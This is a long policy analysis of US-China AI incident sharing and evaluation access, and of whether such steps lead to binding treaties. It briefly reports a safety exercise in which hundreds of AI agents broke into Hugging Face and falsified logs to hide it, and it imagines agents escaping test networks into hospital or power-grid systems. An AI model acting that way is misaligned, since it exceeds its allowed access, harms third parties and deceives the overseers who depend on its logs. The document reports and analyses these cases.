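# Incremental cooperation on AI evaluation access and incident sharing as a path to binding agreements

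## What is being shared, and what a binding agreement would require

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for reporting artificial intelligence (AI) incidents to each other and to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Neither measure limits what either country may build. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's account, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives the Chinese one. The two accounts match in substance, though the White House uses "super intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI".

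Incremental cooperation on AI consists of small, low-stakes technical steps that leave every state free to develop AI as it likes. The two main steps are evaluation access and incident sharing. Evaluation access lets an outside body, such as another state's testing institute, test a model or inspect how its developer tested it. Under incident sharing, states notify one another of harm, near misses or loss of control. Researchers disagree about whether such steps lead to binding agreements on contested matters, above all limits on AI development. The answer depends partly on what each step lets one government learn about another.

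### Evaluation access

Evaluation access can mean several quite different things, and the differences lie in what the tester learns and what the developer gives away.

In querying, the tester sends the model prompts through the kind of interface customers use and reads the responses. Almost anyone with an account can do this once a company has released a model, so formal permission is useful mainly before release. Querying shows how the model behaves for ordinary users, but it is a poorer guide to what the model can do. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but be trained to decline. If the developer's servers record the prompts, the developer can also see what worries the foreign institute.

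Testing with safeguards removed gets rid of much of that ambiguity. Safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, together with separate filters that block such requests or the answers to them. If the company switches off the filters, or supplies a version that it has not trained to refuse, the tester can measure what the model could do for someone who stole it or found a way round its defences. If the tester gets the model to complete a dangerous task, that proves the model is capable of it, but a failed attempt proves less because another tester with better tools or more patience might succeed. The drawback is that during the test, the tester could use the model to cause the harm being tested for, such as a cyberattack. A company may accept that risk with its own government's institute or an ally's, but would find it much harder to accept with a rival's.

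Inspection of internals and records gives access to more than the model's answers. The internals are chiefly the weights, the many numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The records include logs of training runs, the amount of computing power they used, and the developer's own test results. With these an inspector can check whether a company ran the tests it claims to have run, and can begin to reconstruct how it built the model. This information is the most directly relevant to any limit on development, but it is also what a competitor would most want, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. An inspector who reads records on site, under supervision, takes away far less than one who leaves with a copy, so the terms of an inspection matter about as much as permission to inspect.

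When two sides exchange test methods, one hands over its questions, scoring rules or procedures, and the other runs them at home on its own models and keeps the results unless it chooses to share them. Neither side needs access to the other's models. The sender reveals what its testers look for, and a careful reader can also work out what they would miss. Some caution is still needed, because a good test of whether a model can help to make a biological weapon contains a fair amount of information about making one. Washington and Beijing are now discussing this degree of cooperation. The Straits Times, in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A Chinese institute could receive American procedures in such an exchange without learning anything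 new about any American model.

### Incident sharing

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent it built, a system that carries out tasks on the internet with little supervision, and the agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers and shuts them down. Several things have to happen before the US government tells the Chinese government about it.

A company must notice an incident before it can report it, and that can be difficult. Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with models from the US developer OpenAI penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also falsified logs to try to conceal the intrusion. A company that relies on such logs may first learn of an intrusion from the victim.

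Before one government can share an incident with the other, the company involved has to report it to its own government. Unless domestic law requires a report, the company has reasons to wait, since reporting could lead to lawsuits, drive away customers, or attract regulators' attention. Paul Triolo, who works on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents. The information a government shares through an international channel can be no more complete than what its own companies have told it.

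Officials now have the report and must decide whether the incident is serious enough to tell the other side. The September announcement did not make clear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In comments to the news agency AFP, carried by The Straits Times, investment fund founder Stephen Wu named three candidates that have little in common: a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, and a market crash. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, and gives a hospital shutdown as an example. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about anything that touches nuclear command systems.

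Officials will also edit the warnings they share, because a useful warning identifies the system, the flaw and whether the agent is still running, and any of those details may expose a company's secrets or a weakness in American networks. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect such information.

Last, the Chinese official who takes the call has to decide how to interpret it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A prompt notice helps, and a history of accurate notices would help more, but a government that had ordered the attack and wanted to disown it would send much the same message. Even if Beijing believes the notice, it learns only about one event, as another government chose to describe it, and not what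 the model can do in general, how many copies are running, or what the company is training next.

### Legal force and depth

An agreement is binding if it creates obligations under international law, whether or not anyone can enforce them. It is deep to the extent that it makes states act differently from how they would have acted without it. An agreement can have either property without the other, so replacing small voluntary steps with a treaty would not necessarily change what states do.

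| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | Council of Europe AI convention (2024): general standards, with national security and defence largely outside | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968): non-nuclear states give up the right to build nuclear weapons |
| **Not binding** | Bletchley Declaration (2023): a joint statement on the risks of AI, with no limit on development | COCOM (Cold War): Western states withheld arms and strategic goods from the Eastern bloc, without a treaty |

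An agreement's legal force is clear from its text, but its depth is harder to judge because it depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and it can differ between parties. *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) describes the nuclear treaty as an exchange in which non-nuclear states forgo the bomb and receive equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. A state with the means and motive to build a bomb gave up a great deal by joining, while a state with neither gave up almost nothing. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) operated by informal agreement, but its members applied common lists through their own export laws and gave up sales that some of their firms wanted to make. The September arrangement between the United States and China is in the same category as the Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted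 at Britain's AI safety summit. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) says the declaration acknowledged high risks but did not aim at enforceable rules.

The Council of Europe's convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but it requires little of its parties on the matters in dispute. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the text in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that the treaty is open to countries outside Europe. Irish Tech News's *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU among the first signatories. The parties agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Csernatoni wrote soon after the signing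 that the treaty could be seen as a set of minimum standards with few obligations, and that it lacked a robust mechanism for compliance reporting and enforcement.

She also thought it unclear whether the convention covered national security, but Article 3 is fairly clear on this. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, and matters of national defence are excluded altogether. The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with rights. A government could therefore ratify the convention and fully comply with it without limiting the training of more powerful models.

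Even so, ratification has been slow. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, about twenty months after signing, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member. In mid-2026 the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still listed no date of entry into force for the EU and no ratification by Canada, Japan or Israel. China had not signed the convention.

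### The core questions

An agreement on advanced AI that was both binding and deep would have to settle whether to limit AI development, where to set the limit, who verifies it, and who bears the cost.

Baker identifies three things that binding rules could govern: particular uses of AI, the development of AI systems, and the inputs to development, chiefly computing power. Rules about use are the simplest, but they do little about a system that malfunctions or escapes control while doing something permitted, and they do not prevent an unrestrained race. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The American position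 on a general limit is, for now, close to a refusal. In remarks quoted by Stan, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, but that position concerns who should govern and does not commit Beijing to a limit either.

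If states did want a limit, they would need a threshold, because small systems pose little risk. Baker suggests basing it on a system's size or expected capability, with a procedure for revising it as the technology changes. States would also have to decide what happens at the threshold. Baker's options include a duty to notify other parties before training an advanced system and a much more demanding duty to obtain their approval, which would give those parties part of the decision. Baker also lists mandatory warnings about security incidents, so a treaty could make incident sharing a legal duty without settling any of the core questions.

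Verification is difficult partly because private companies build most of the leading models. A state would have to bind its companies through domestic law, and the other parties would want a way to check what those companies declare and to detect what they leave out. Baker regards computing power as the most practical thing to monitor, since chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and track.

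How much each state gives up may be the hardest point to negotiate. A freeze at today's level would preserve the leader's advantage, while a somewhat higher ceiling would let the follower catch up. The nuclear treaty offered states peaceful technology in return for restraint, and Baker sketches a similar exchange, in which states that accept the restrictions gain access to the most advanced AI systems. Current practice is to restrict access instead. AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

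### Three positions

There are three views on whether small steps bring states closer to settling these questions. The first is that they lead to binding agreements, because technical cooperation builds the trust and institutions that a harder bargain needs. The second is that they are worth having as confidence-building measures, usually voluntary steps that keep rivals from misreading each other, but do not lead to a treaty. The third and most sceptical is that they make no progress on the core questions and may use up the time and attention those questions need.

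The disagreement turns on five points.

- What does conduct at low stakes reveal? A government that reports incidents honestly when honesty is cheap may or may not keep to a limit when cheating would pay.
- What does history show? Arms control, European integration and the treaties on pollution, nuclear safety and health offer precedents, and the dispute is over which of them resemble AI and whether the early steps caused the later ones.
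- Can evaluation access and incident reports verify a limit? They give a view of models that a state has agreed to show and events that it has agreed to report, while a state tempted to cheat would do so elsewhere.
- What has AI cooperation produced so far? Governments have been holding summits on AI safety since 2023, long enough to ask whether anything binding has grown out of them.
- Is there time? More than ten years passed between the first UN discussions on supervising nuclear material and the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Baker points out, and he doubts that states will have that long with AI.

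## The case that small steps lead to binding agreements

The optimistic view that technical cooperation grows into binding agreement comes from functionalism, a theory of international relations that the political scientist David Mitrany set out in a 1943 pamphlet, *A Working Peace System*. In 1958, Ernst Haas reworked it into a theory of European integration and called the process spillover.

### Functionalism and spillover

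After the League of Nations failed to contain the crises of the 1930s, many internationalists concluded that states should hand some of their powers to a federation or a world government. Mitrany thought they should start with practical tasks instead, because governments that would never agree on who should rule could still agree on how to run a railway or manage a river. He proposed separate international agencies, each with only the powers its task required. *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim, 2013) traces the idea partly to Mitrany's years in 1930s America, where he studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that managed one river system across several states. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization* (1948), Mitrany complained that reformers would sooner fight over a theory than work together on a problem.

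Mitrany hoped that once people in different countries depended on the same services, their political quarrels would lose some of their force. He did not predict that a shipping agency would lead to a disarmament treaty, so anyone who cites him to show that incident sharing leads to a limit on AI development is going beyond what he claimed.

He also gave business a large part in the process, and was political adviser to the multinational Unilever from 1943 to 1960. On Rosenboim's reading, he expected governments to adopt methods of cooperation that companies had developed, and the reformed public bodies to then regulate those companies. This part of the theory suits AI fairly well, since private companies build the leading models and were testing them for dangerous abilities before any government had an institute to do so.

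Haas's *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) is a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six states had placed two industries under a common authority. Like Mitrany, Haas started from practical tasks, but he differed on who drives the process. Niemann and Schmitter (2009) point out that Mitrany set no territorial limit and considered popular support important, whereas Haas and the other neofunctionalists wrote about regions and focused on the attitudes of elites, such as officials, party leaders and heads of business associations. Haas assumed that these elites pursue their own interests. In his account, they try a common institution when national governments cannot give them what they want, and they ask it to do more if it serves them well.

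Spillover takes three forms. Functional spillover occurs when cooperation on one task works poorly without cooperation on another. A common market in coal works badly while national railways charge more to carry foreign coal, so states that have agreed on coal come under pressure to agree on freight rates. Political spillover occurs when interest groups and officials see that a common body makes decisions that affect them. They direct their lobbying towards it, and some begin to advocate giving it more power. In cultivated spillover, the common body's own staff broker deals, link issues so that each state gains something, and propose new tasks for themselves. Haas described this brokering, and Jeppe Tranholm-Mikkelsen later named it "cultivated spillover" in 1991.

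Scholars dispute how much weight Haas put on spillover. Rosamond, in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, questions the standard charge that he relied on it too heavily, and Haas also wrote of "spillback", in which integration reverses. The theory's founders also wanted it to come true, which is more awkward for anyone who borrows it. Haas said he meant only to describe, explain and predict, but Niemann and Schmitter find considerable sympathy for European unification in his writing and regard the theory as a guide to action too. They add that Jean Monnet, one of the Community's architects, had recognised the importance of functional spillover before it had an academic name. Some of the people whose behaviour Haas was explaining were therefore already acting on the idea.

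### Five mechanisms

Coal and steel firms wanted to trade, whereas the two rivals in advanced AI each want to be ahead. Anyone who expects small steps to lead to binding agreements therefore has to show how an exchange of test methods or an incident channel could start a similar process. There are five plausible ways this could happen.

Governments that test AI models in the same way can agree on a limit that both understand. Suppose two governments want to forbid models that would give a novice serious help in making a pathogen. A treaty containing only that ban would achieve little, because each government could test its own models with its own questions and announce that they had passed. Now suppose their institutes have spent two years running the same test on the same freely available models. At first the scores differ, because one institute allows ten attempts at each question and the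 other allows one, or because one lets the model search the web. The institutes settle these details, since otherwise neither can use the other's results. Negotiators can then define the limit as a score on a named test under stated conditions, and both sides know roughly what it means. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a similar progression, in which institutes agree on the steps of a good evaluation and their governments create a standard by putting those steps into domestic rules.

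Belfield also sees a sign of harmonisation in several jurisdictions' extra scrutiny of models trained with more than about 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The agreement is looser than he suggests, because the EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25, ten times lower, and in January 2025 Donald Trump revoked the American order that contained the higher figure. Still, both figures use the same unit, which is most of what this mechanism requires.

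Repeated contact builds working relations between officials. If a Chinese official has spoken every month with the American who sends him incident notices, even just about minor faults and false alarms, he knows which agency she speaks for, whether her earlier notices were accurate, and what she does when she has no answer. He can then give his superiors some idea of how far to trust her next notice. Knowing each other also helps in a negotiation, where officials spend much of their time finding out what the other side means and who can approve it. In a memorandum that Belfield quotes, the British and American institutes planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and agreed to explore staff exchanges. Such cooperation is easy for close allies. Contact achieves less between rivals, because trust between two officials does not commit their governments, and either government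 can move its official to another post.

Institutions acquire staff and budgets, and the staff have an interest in more cooperation. When Belfield wrote, the international AI summits had no permanent secretariat, and each host government supplied its own. He proposed a standing one to continue work between summits and check whether companies were keeping their safety commitments. If its staff also collected incident reports, they would soon find that they could not compare them, because one company would count an agent that slips past a network filter as an incident and another would not. They would ask for a common definition, then notice that the reports lacked the test results needed to explain the failures, and ask for those too. Each request would help the staff do their existing job and give the office a little more authority, so no one would need to plan the expansion. Companies may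 even support the requests since, as Belfield says, they do not want to supply slightly different information to a dozen regulators.

Shared incident data changes what governments believe about the risk. A government that thinks its rival's models are dangerous and its own are safe has little reason to accept a limit on both. If American, Chinese and British laboratories all report agents that falsified their logs, as the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did, the fault starts to look like a result of how everyone trains agents. Each government then has reason to worry about its own country's models.

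But someone has to interpret the reports. In 1992 Peter Haas, Ernst's son, explained how expert interpretation reaches governments through what he called an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share certain values, a view of what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. In AI they might be researchers who want to prevent loss of control, agree on which training methods make it more likely, accept the same experiments as evidence, and want governments to act on the results. Such a community has most influence when officials are unsure about a problem and ask for advice. Its members then define the problem and set out the options, and some of them take jobs in ministries. Because the community crosses borders, Chinese and American officials can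 hear the same diagnosis from their own scientists, whom they trust more than the other country's diplomats.

AI does not clearly have a community of this kind yet. Belfield concedes that scientists have reached no consensus on how far advanced AI threatens national security. Critics of the nuclear analogy emphasize this, because the main states did agree on the scale of the nuclear danger in 1957. Belfield replies that evaluations will supply the missing evidence.

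A change of belief could matter a great deal. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) compares two views of a contest between two states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. It scores each outcome for each state, with higher scores being better.

| What the state believes | Both refrain | It races alone | Both race | It refrains alone |
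|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing serves its interest | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing endangers the winner too | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A state that holds the view in the top row does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival refrains, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had refrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute this view of the payoffs to advocates of racing. They argue that the dangers of a race, such as losing control of the system or provoking a preventive war, fall on the winner as well, and that cooperation reduces them. That gives the payoffs in the bottom row, a stag hunt. In this game, racing is the better choice only if the rival races, so a state that expects its rival to refrain should refrain too. On these numbers, restraint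 is the better choice once the state puts the chance of its rival refraining above one in three. The fraction is only an illustration, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order.

Incident data might move a government from the top row to the bottom one, and good working relations might lead it to expect more restraint from the other side. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not make that claim for incident sharing, so the optimist has to argue for that link. The data could also have the opposite effect. A defence ministry that reads about hundreds of agents breaking into a company's network may decide that it needs similar agents.

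Finally, governments can reuse procedures that they first tried on easy matters. For example, an American company could let a Chinese tester examine an obsolete model in a supervised room, on the company's own machines, under rules about what the tester may take away. A leak would do the company little harm, and both sides would learn whether the rules work. If they do, the company could apply them to a newer model with less fear. Similarly, a channel built for incident notices would already have a desk in each capital and rules on confidentiality, and the same desks could handle the advance notices of training runs that Baker suggests.

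Trade secrets are a good reason to start small. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. He suggests that inspectors in data centres might at first only check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. A company that objects to inspection in principle will still object, but negotiators could show it what an inspection had involved elsewhere.

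### Proposals for AI

Belfield sets out the fullest sequence for AI, with five phases leading to an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). National AI safety institutes begin by testing the generation of models that he expected to appear around 2025. They then build up their international network, with secure ways to share data and do joint research. The AI summits turn the results into common safeguards. Monitoring comes next, starting with a light check that companies have published the documents they promised. Later it would use cryptographic methods that show whether chips are being used for an undeclared training run without revealing the computation itself. Inspectors try out audits of data centres only in the last phase.

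Belfield would back the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's safeguards. The agreement would also grow in stages, starting with a registry of chips, which might need reports from only six companies. It would then add a paper trail of who holds each chip, security features in the chips, and a formal link to the agency. He expects the early structures to create pressure to close loopholes, harmonise standards and stop free-riding. This is functional spillover, though he does not use the term.

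Belfield's plan does not rely on spillover alone, though. Trust and habit support the earlier steps, but states would join the chip agreement largely because they would otherwise lose access to chips. Belfield also thinks an agency of American allies without China is the more likely outcome, given the general antagonism, Chinese objections to chip controls and Western fears of espionage. His sequence therefore offers little evidence on whether an incident channel between Washington and Beijing would lead to a limit that both accept.

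His nuclear precedent also supports his case somewhat less than it appears to. He notes that the IAEA's early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that its model agreement on inspections came about thirteen years after the agency's founding in 1957. But states drew up that agreement to carry out the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty therefore led to the deeper inspections, although having an agency already in place made the treaty easier to operate.

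Some Chinese and Western scientists have endorsed a similar sequence. In September 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings whose participants include Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, issued a statement in Venice. It called for an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopted basic measures, such as registering models and disclosing information about them. The body could take up verification methods over time. The scientists recommended this sequence but did not claim that registration would create demand for verification.

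A framework convention would give a sequence of small steps a legal form. States would first accept general duties and a standing forum, then add specific limits by protocol. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed one for AI in 2024. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is also called a framework convention, but it excludes defence and much research, which makes it an unpromising place to add a limit on AI development. Baker describes a different approach, in which a small group of states quickly concludes an agreement, leaves it open to others, and pledges to work towards a global regime. This would bring more states into the agreement without necessarily making its obligations stricter.

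Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum strongly favour cooperation, but they do not arrange it in steps. They list six areas in which states could work together: safety techniques, protection against severe misuse, the alignment of AI with human values, society's capacity to adapt, infrastructure for AI agents, and the verification and enforcement of rules. They call most forms of cooperation largely independent of one another. If so, states can start wherever agreement is easiest, and failure in one area need not block the rest. But independence also makes functional spillover less likely, because spillover requires work in one area to go badly until states cooperate in the next. Verification and enforcement are the exception, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think they would make many other forms of cooperation more likely. In that case, the demanding measures would help bring about the easier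 ones, which is roughly the reverse of the order optimists expect.

Baker makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. He expects existing voluntary initiatives to strongly affect the design and legal form of any binding regime that follows. His claim is about what a treaty would look like if states decided to have one. He mentions that a sudden jump in capabilities, a shift in world politics, or an AI incident with global impact might lead them to that decision.

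### What the position predicts

If small steps do lead to binding agreements, later agreements should require more of states than earlier ones and rely on bodies and methods that states have already developed. Both predictions must hold. A long series of declarations and dialogues that never increased any state's commitments would count against the position. So would a strict treaty that governments negotiated from scratch after a disaster, with new institutions and new tests.

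The effect of small steps is hard to judge when a strict treaty follows a disaster and also uses an existing network of institutes. Baker's account allows for this case, since the crisis could create the will for a treaty that then takes its form from the institutes. Crediting the small steps with more than that would require evidence that institute staff or companies pushed for a deeper agreement before the crisis, or that negotiators accepted a limit because a test or a channel already worked. Comparing pairs of states provides limited evidence, because allies that share test results are also more likely to sign treaties with each other, and friendship could explain both.

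The prediction also needs a deadline, because without one it could never be shown to be wrong. Belfield allows years or decades for his institutions, so a full test is a long way off, but smaller signs should appear sooner. For the channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, one sign would be that the officials who run it ask for something the announcement did not promise, such as the test results behind a reported incident, and either government decides to hand it over.

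## The case that small steps are useful but lead to no treaty

An incident channel could be worth having even if it never leads to a treaty. People who take this view judge the channel, and any exchange of test methods, by the accidents and misreadings they prevent. Some think a treaty limiting AI is out of reach, while others, including the Trump administration, think it would be a mistake.

### Preventing accidental conflict

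Erica Lonergan, in War on the Rocks (2026), argues that the US-China dialogue and incident channel should be judged as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures suit rivals because they require only one shared interest. Washington and Beijing may both want to win the AI race, but neither wants a machine's mistake to start a war. The think tank CNAS (2021) proposed confidence-building measures for military AI on the same grounds.

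AI could cause such a war in several ways. Lonergan cites research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises. An official who relied on a model's advice might therefore escalate too readily. She also says that in spring 2026, during the American military operation against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China. An incident channel might not have helped in that case, because one government uses it to warn the other, and a government cannot warn its rival about a false report it has never seen. It would have helped only if the misled government had used it to check with its rival before acting.

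The nuclear danger may be smaller than these cases suggest. Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, accepts that AI could cause accidents and miscalculation, but thinks its effect on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the forces that could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government confident in those forces can wait when a warning is ambiguous. Governments have no such reassurance in cyberattacks and conventional clashes, so an incident channel might be most useful there.

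CNAS (2026) expects the two countries to remain fierce rivals. It says that talks can at best stop AI from setting off crises and help leaders halt a slide into conflict.

### An intrusion with and without a warning

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that looks for software flaws, and the agent escapes the test network and gets into the control system of a Chinese power grid. Chinese engineers find the intruder and trace it to American servers. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports a warning from experts that if an AI system launched a military cyber operation or interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. The officials responsible for the grid could face a similar decision.

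To illustrate with invented numbers how far a message might change the officials' minds, suppose they think an accident and an attack equally likely, and so expect 50 of each among 100 such intrusions. Washington would notice 40 of the 50 accidents in time and report them. It would also claim an accident after 20 of the 50 attacks, as cover. Of the 60 intrusions that come with a message, 20 are attacks, so a message lowers the chance of an attack only from one in two to one in three.

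A message would be more convincing if it helped the victim. Washington could send the passwords the agent has stolen and the addresses it is working from, which would let Chinese engineers lock it out. A government that had ordered the attack would seldom share that information. If it shared such details after only 4 of the 50 attacks, and still reported 40 accidents this way, the chance that a reported accident was really an attack would fall to 4 in 44, or one in eleven.

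An official can also learn from silence. In the first version, no message follows 10 of the accidents and 30 of the attacks, so an official who hears nothing should put the chance of an attack at three in four. This is a drawback of the channel, because once Beijing expects Washington to report accidents, an accident that the American company has not yet noticed looks more like an attack than it would without the channel.

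Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline between the US and China for AI incidents. According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, officials could use it to say whether an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In the first few minutes, they may only be able to say honestly that it is still under investigation.

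Even a prompt and honest message can come too late. BOL News describes a spiral in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before officials have worked out what happened. Partly for this reason, Melanie Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. A report from Brookings, her think tank, distinguishes measures that make an AI-powered military crisis less likely from measures that limit the damage once one begins. Sisson's rule would mainly help prevent a crisis, and the hotline would mainly help limit the damage, but the hotline also depends on the rule because people need time to talk. Neither government has formally adopted these proposals, and experts doubt that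 the existing military channel between the two countries works well in a fast crisis.

### Why a treaty is unlikely

Lonergan expects great powers to refuse to limit AI, for several reasons. AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that the same chips and models can serve a bank or an army. A limit on the technology itself would therefore restrict much of the economy, while cheating on a limit that covered only military use would be hard to detect. A state that wanted to prove its compliance might also have to reveal what its systems can do. Finally, governments do not know how much military advantage AI will eventually bring, and are reluctant to give up something that may prove decisive.

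Conditions for arms control in general are also poor. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Lonergan sees little interest among the great powers in new agreements. About two weeks after her article appeared, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). The pledge shows slightly more interest than she described, but it does not limit any country's forces.

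Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in comments published by The Straits Times. He thinks Trump feels free to approve talks on AI because Trump is confident that America is ahead. If Chan is right, the talks may be fragile, since a Chinese model that matched the best American ones could remove that confidence.

Even a weak statement can take a long time to negotiate. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone disputes. An opinion article in Mint says this took more than a year to negotiate.

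An optimist could accept this description of 2026 and still expect the situation to change, because common test methods might reduce the uncertainty about what AI can do, and practice with inspections might make cheating easier to detect. But talks cannot make AI less dual-use, and they do little to reduce the value of a lead to the country that has it. The disagreement is largely about which of these obstacles matters most.

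### Cooperation outside treaties

Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, seeks non-treaty agreements. It doubts that governments can adapt arms control between two Cold War superpowers to three nuclear peers with unresolved disputes. It adds that polarised politics in Western democracies and strongman rule elsewhere could prevent governments from negotiating or carrying out a treaty. But concern about AI has created momentum for cooperation, which Perry World House credits with modest progress on nuclear risks. It has started a project to find measures at the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing and Washington might both accept.

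Perry World House argues that an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years because armed forces absorb AI slowly, as they have to change their training, doctrine and routines. It says this pace matters more than the speed of AI development, which critics often say is too fast for any agreement to keep up with. It also sees the role of private companies as an advantage, because some of their standards and testing practices are already public and an agreement can refer to them more easily than to a secret military programme.

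The first reply works well for AI in nuclear command systems, which armed forces control, but less well for the agent in the power grid, because a company can release a new model or lose control of it whether or not any army has adopted it. Perry World House is writing about nuclear risk, and its argument gives little reason to expect an informal agreement on AI development to last as long.

Informal agreements can also be too vague to guide anyone. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent described an understanding on military decisions, but VOA reports that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Jiang wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control", because otherwise both could use the phrase while giving their machines very different amounts of freedom. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors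 could start or escalate a war are still lacking. Working through such scenarios together would be a modest task and would give both sides something more definite to agree on. With a clear definition, each government could also notice when the other departed from it. Lonergan counts such early warning among the benefits of confidence-building, even when no one can enforce the rule.

### The case against binding limits

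The Trump administration objects to global limits on AI in principle. On 19 November 2026, Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" and that he would not allow anything to "control or stifle" the technology (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He also called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. An incident channel is compatible with that position because it helps manage the bad elements without stopping any AI development.

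The main argument is about keeping America's lead in AI. Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI wins. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, argued on Fox News that it would be impossible to check whether China kept any commitment. Unlike in the Cold War, he said, "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

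A freeze at current levels would preserve America's lead if both countries kept to it, so Sacks's argument depends heavily on his claim about verification. If inspectors could detect a large undeclared training run, he would need a different reason to reject a freeze.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to Beijing without signing anything. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, bases part of its case on the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleship construction. By the time Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, the other signatories had spent years building and planning their fleets around the limits. The danger is real for any state that keeps its promises, because a limit shapes its industry and plans as well as its current weapons. But the treaty also held Japan to about three-fifths of America's battleship tonnage. To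 show that the United States lost by signing, R Street would have to compare the fleet Japan had in 1934 with the one it would have built without a treaty.

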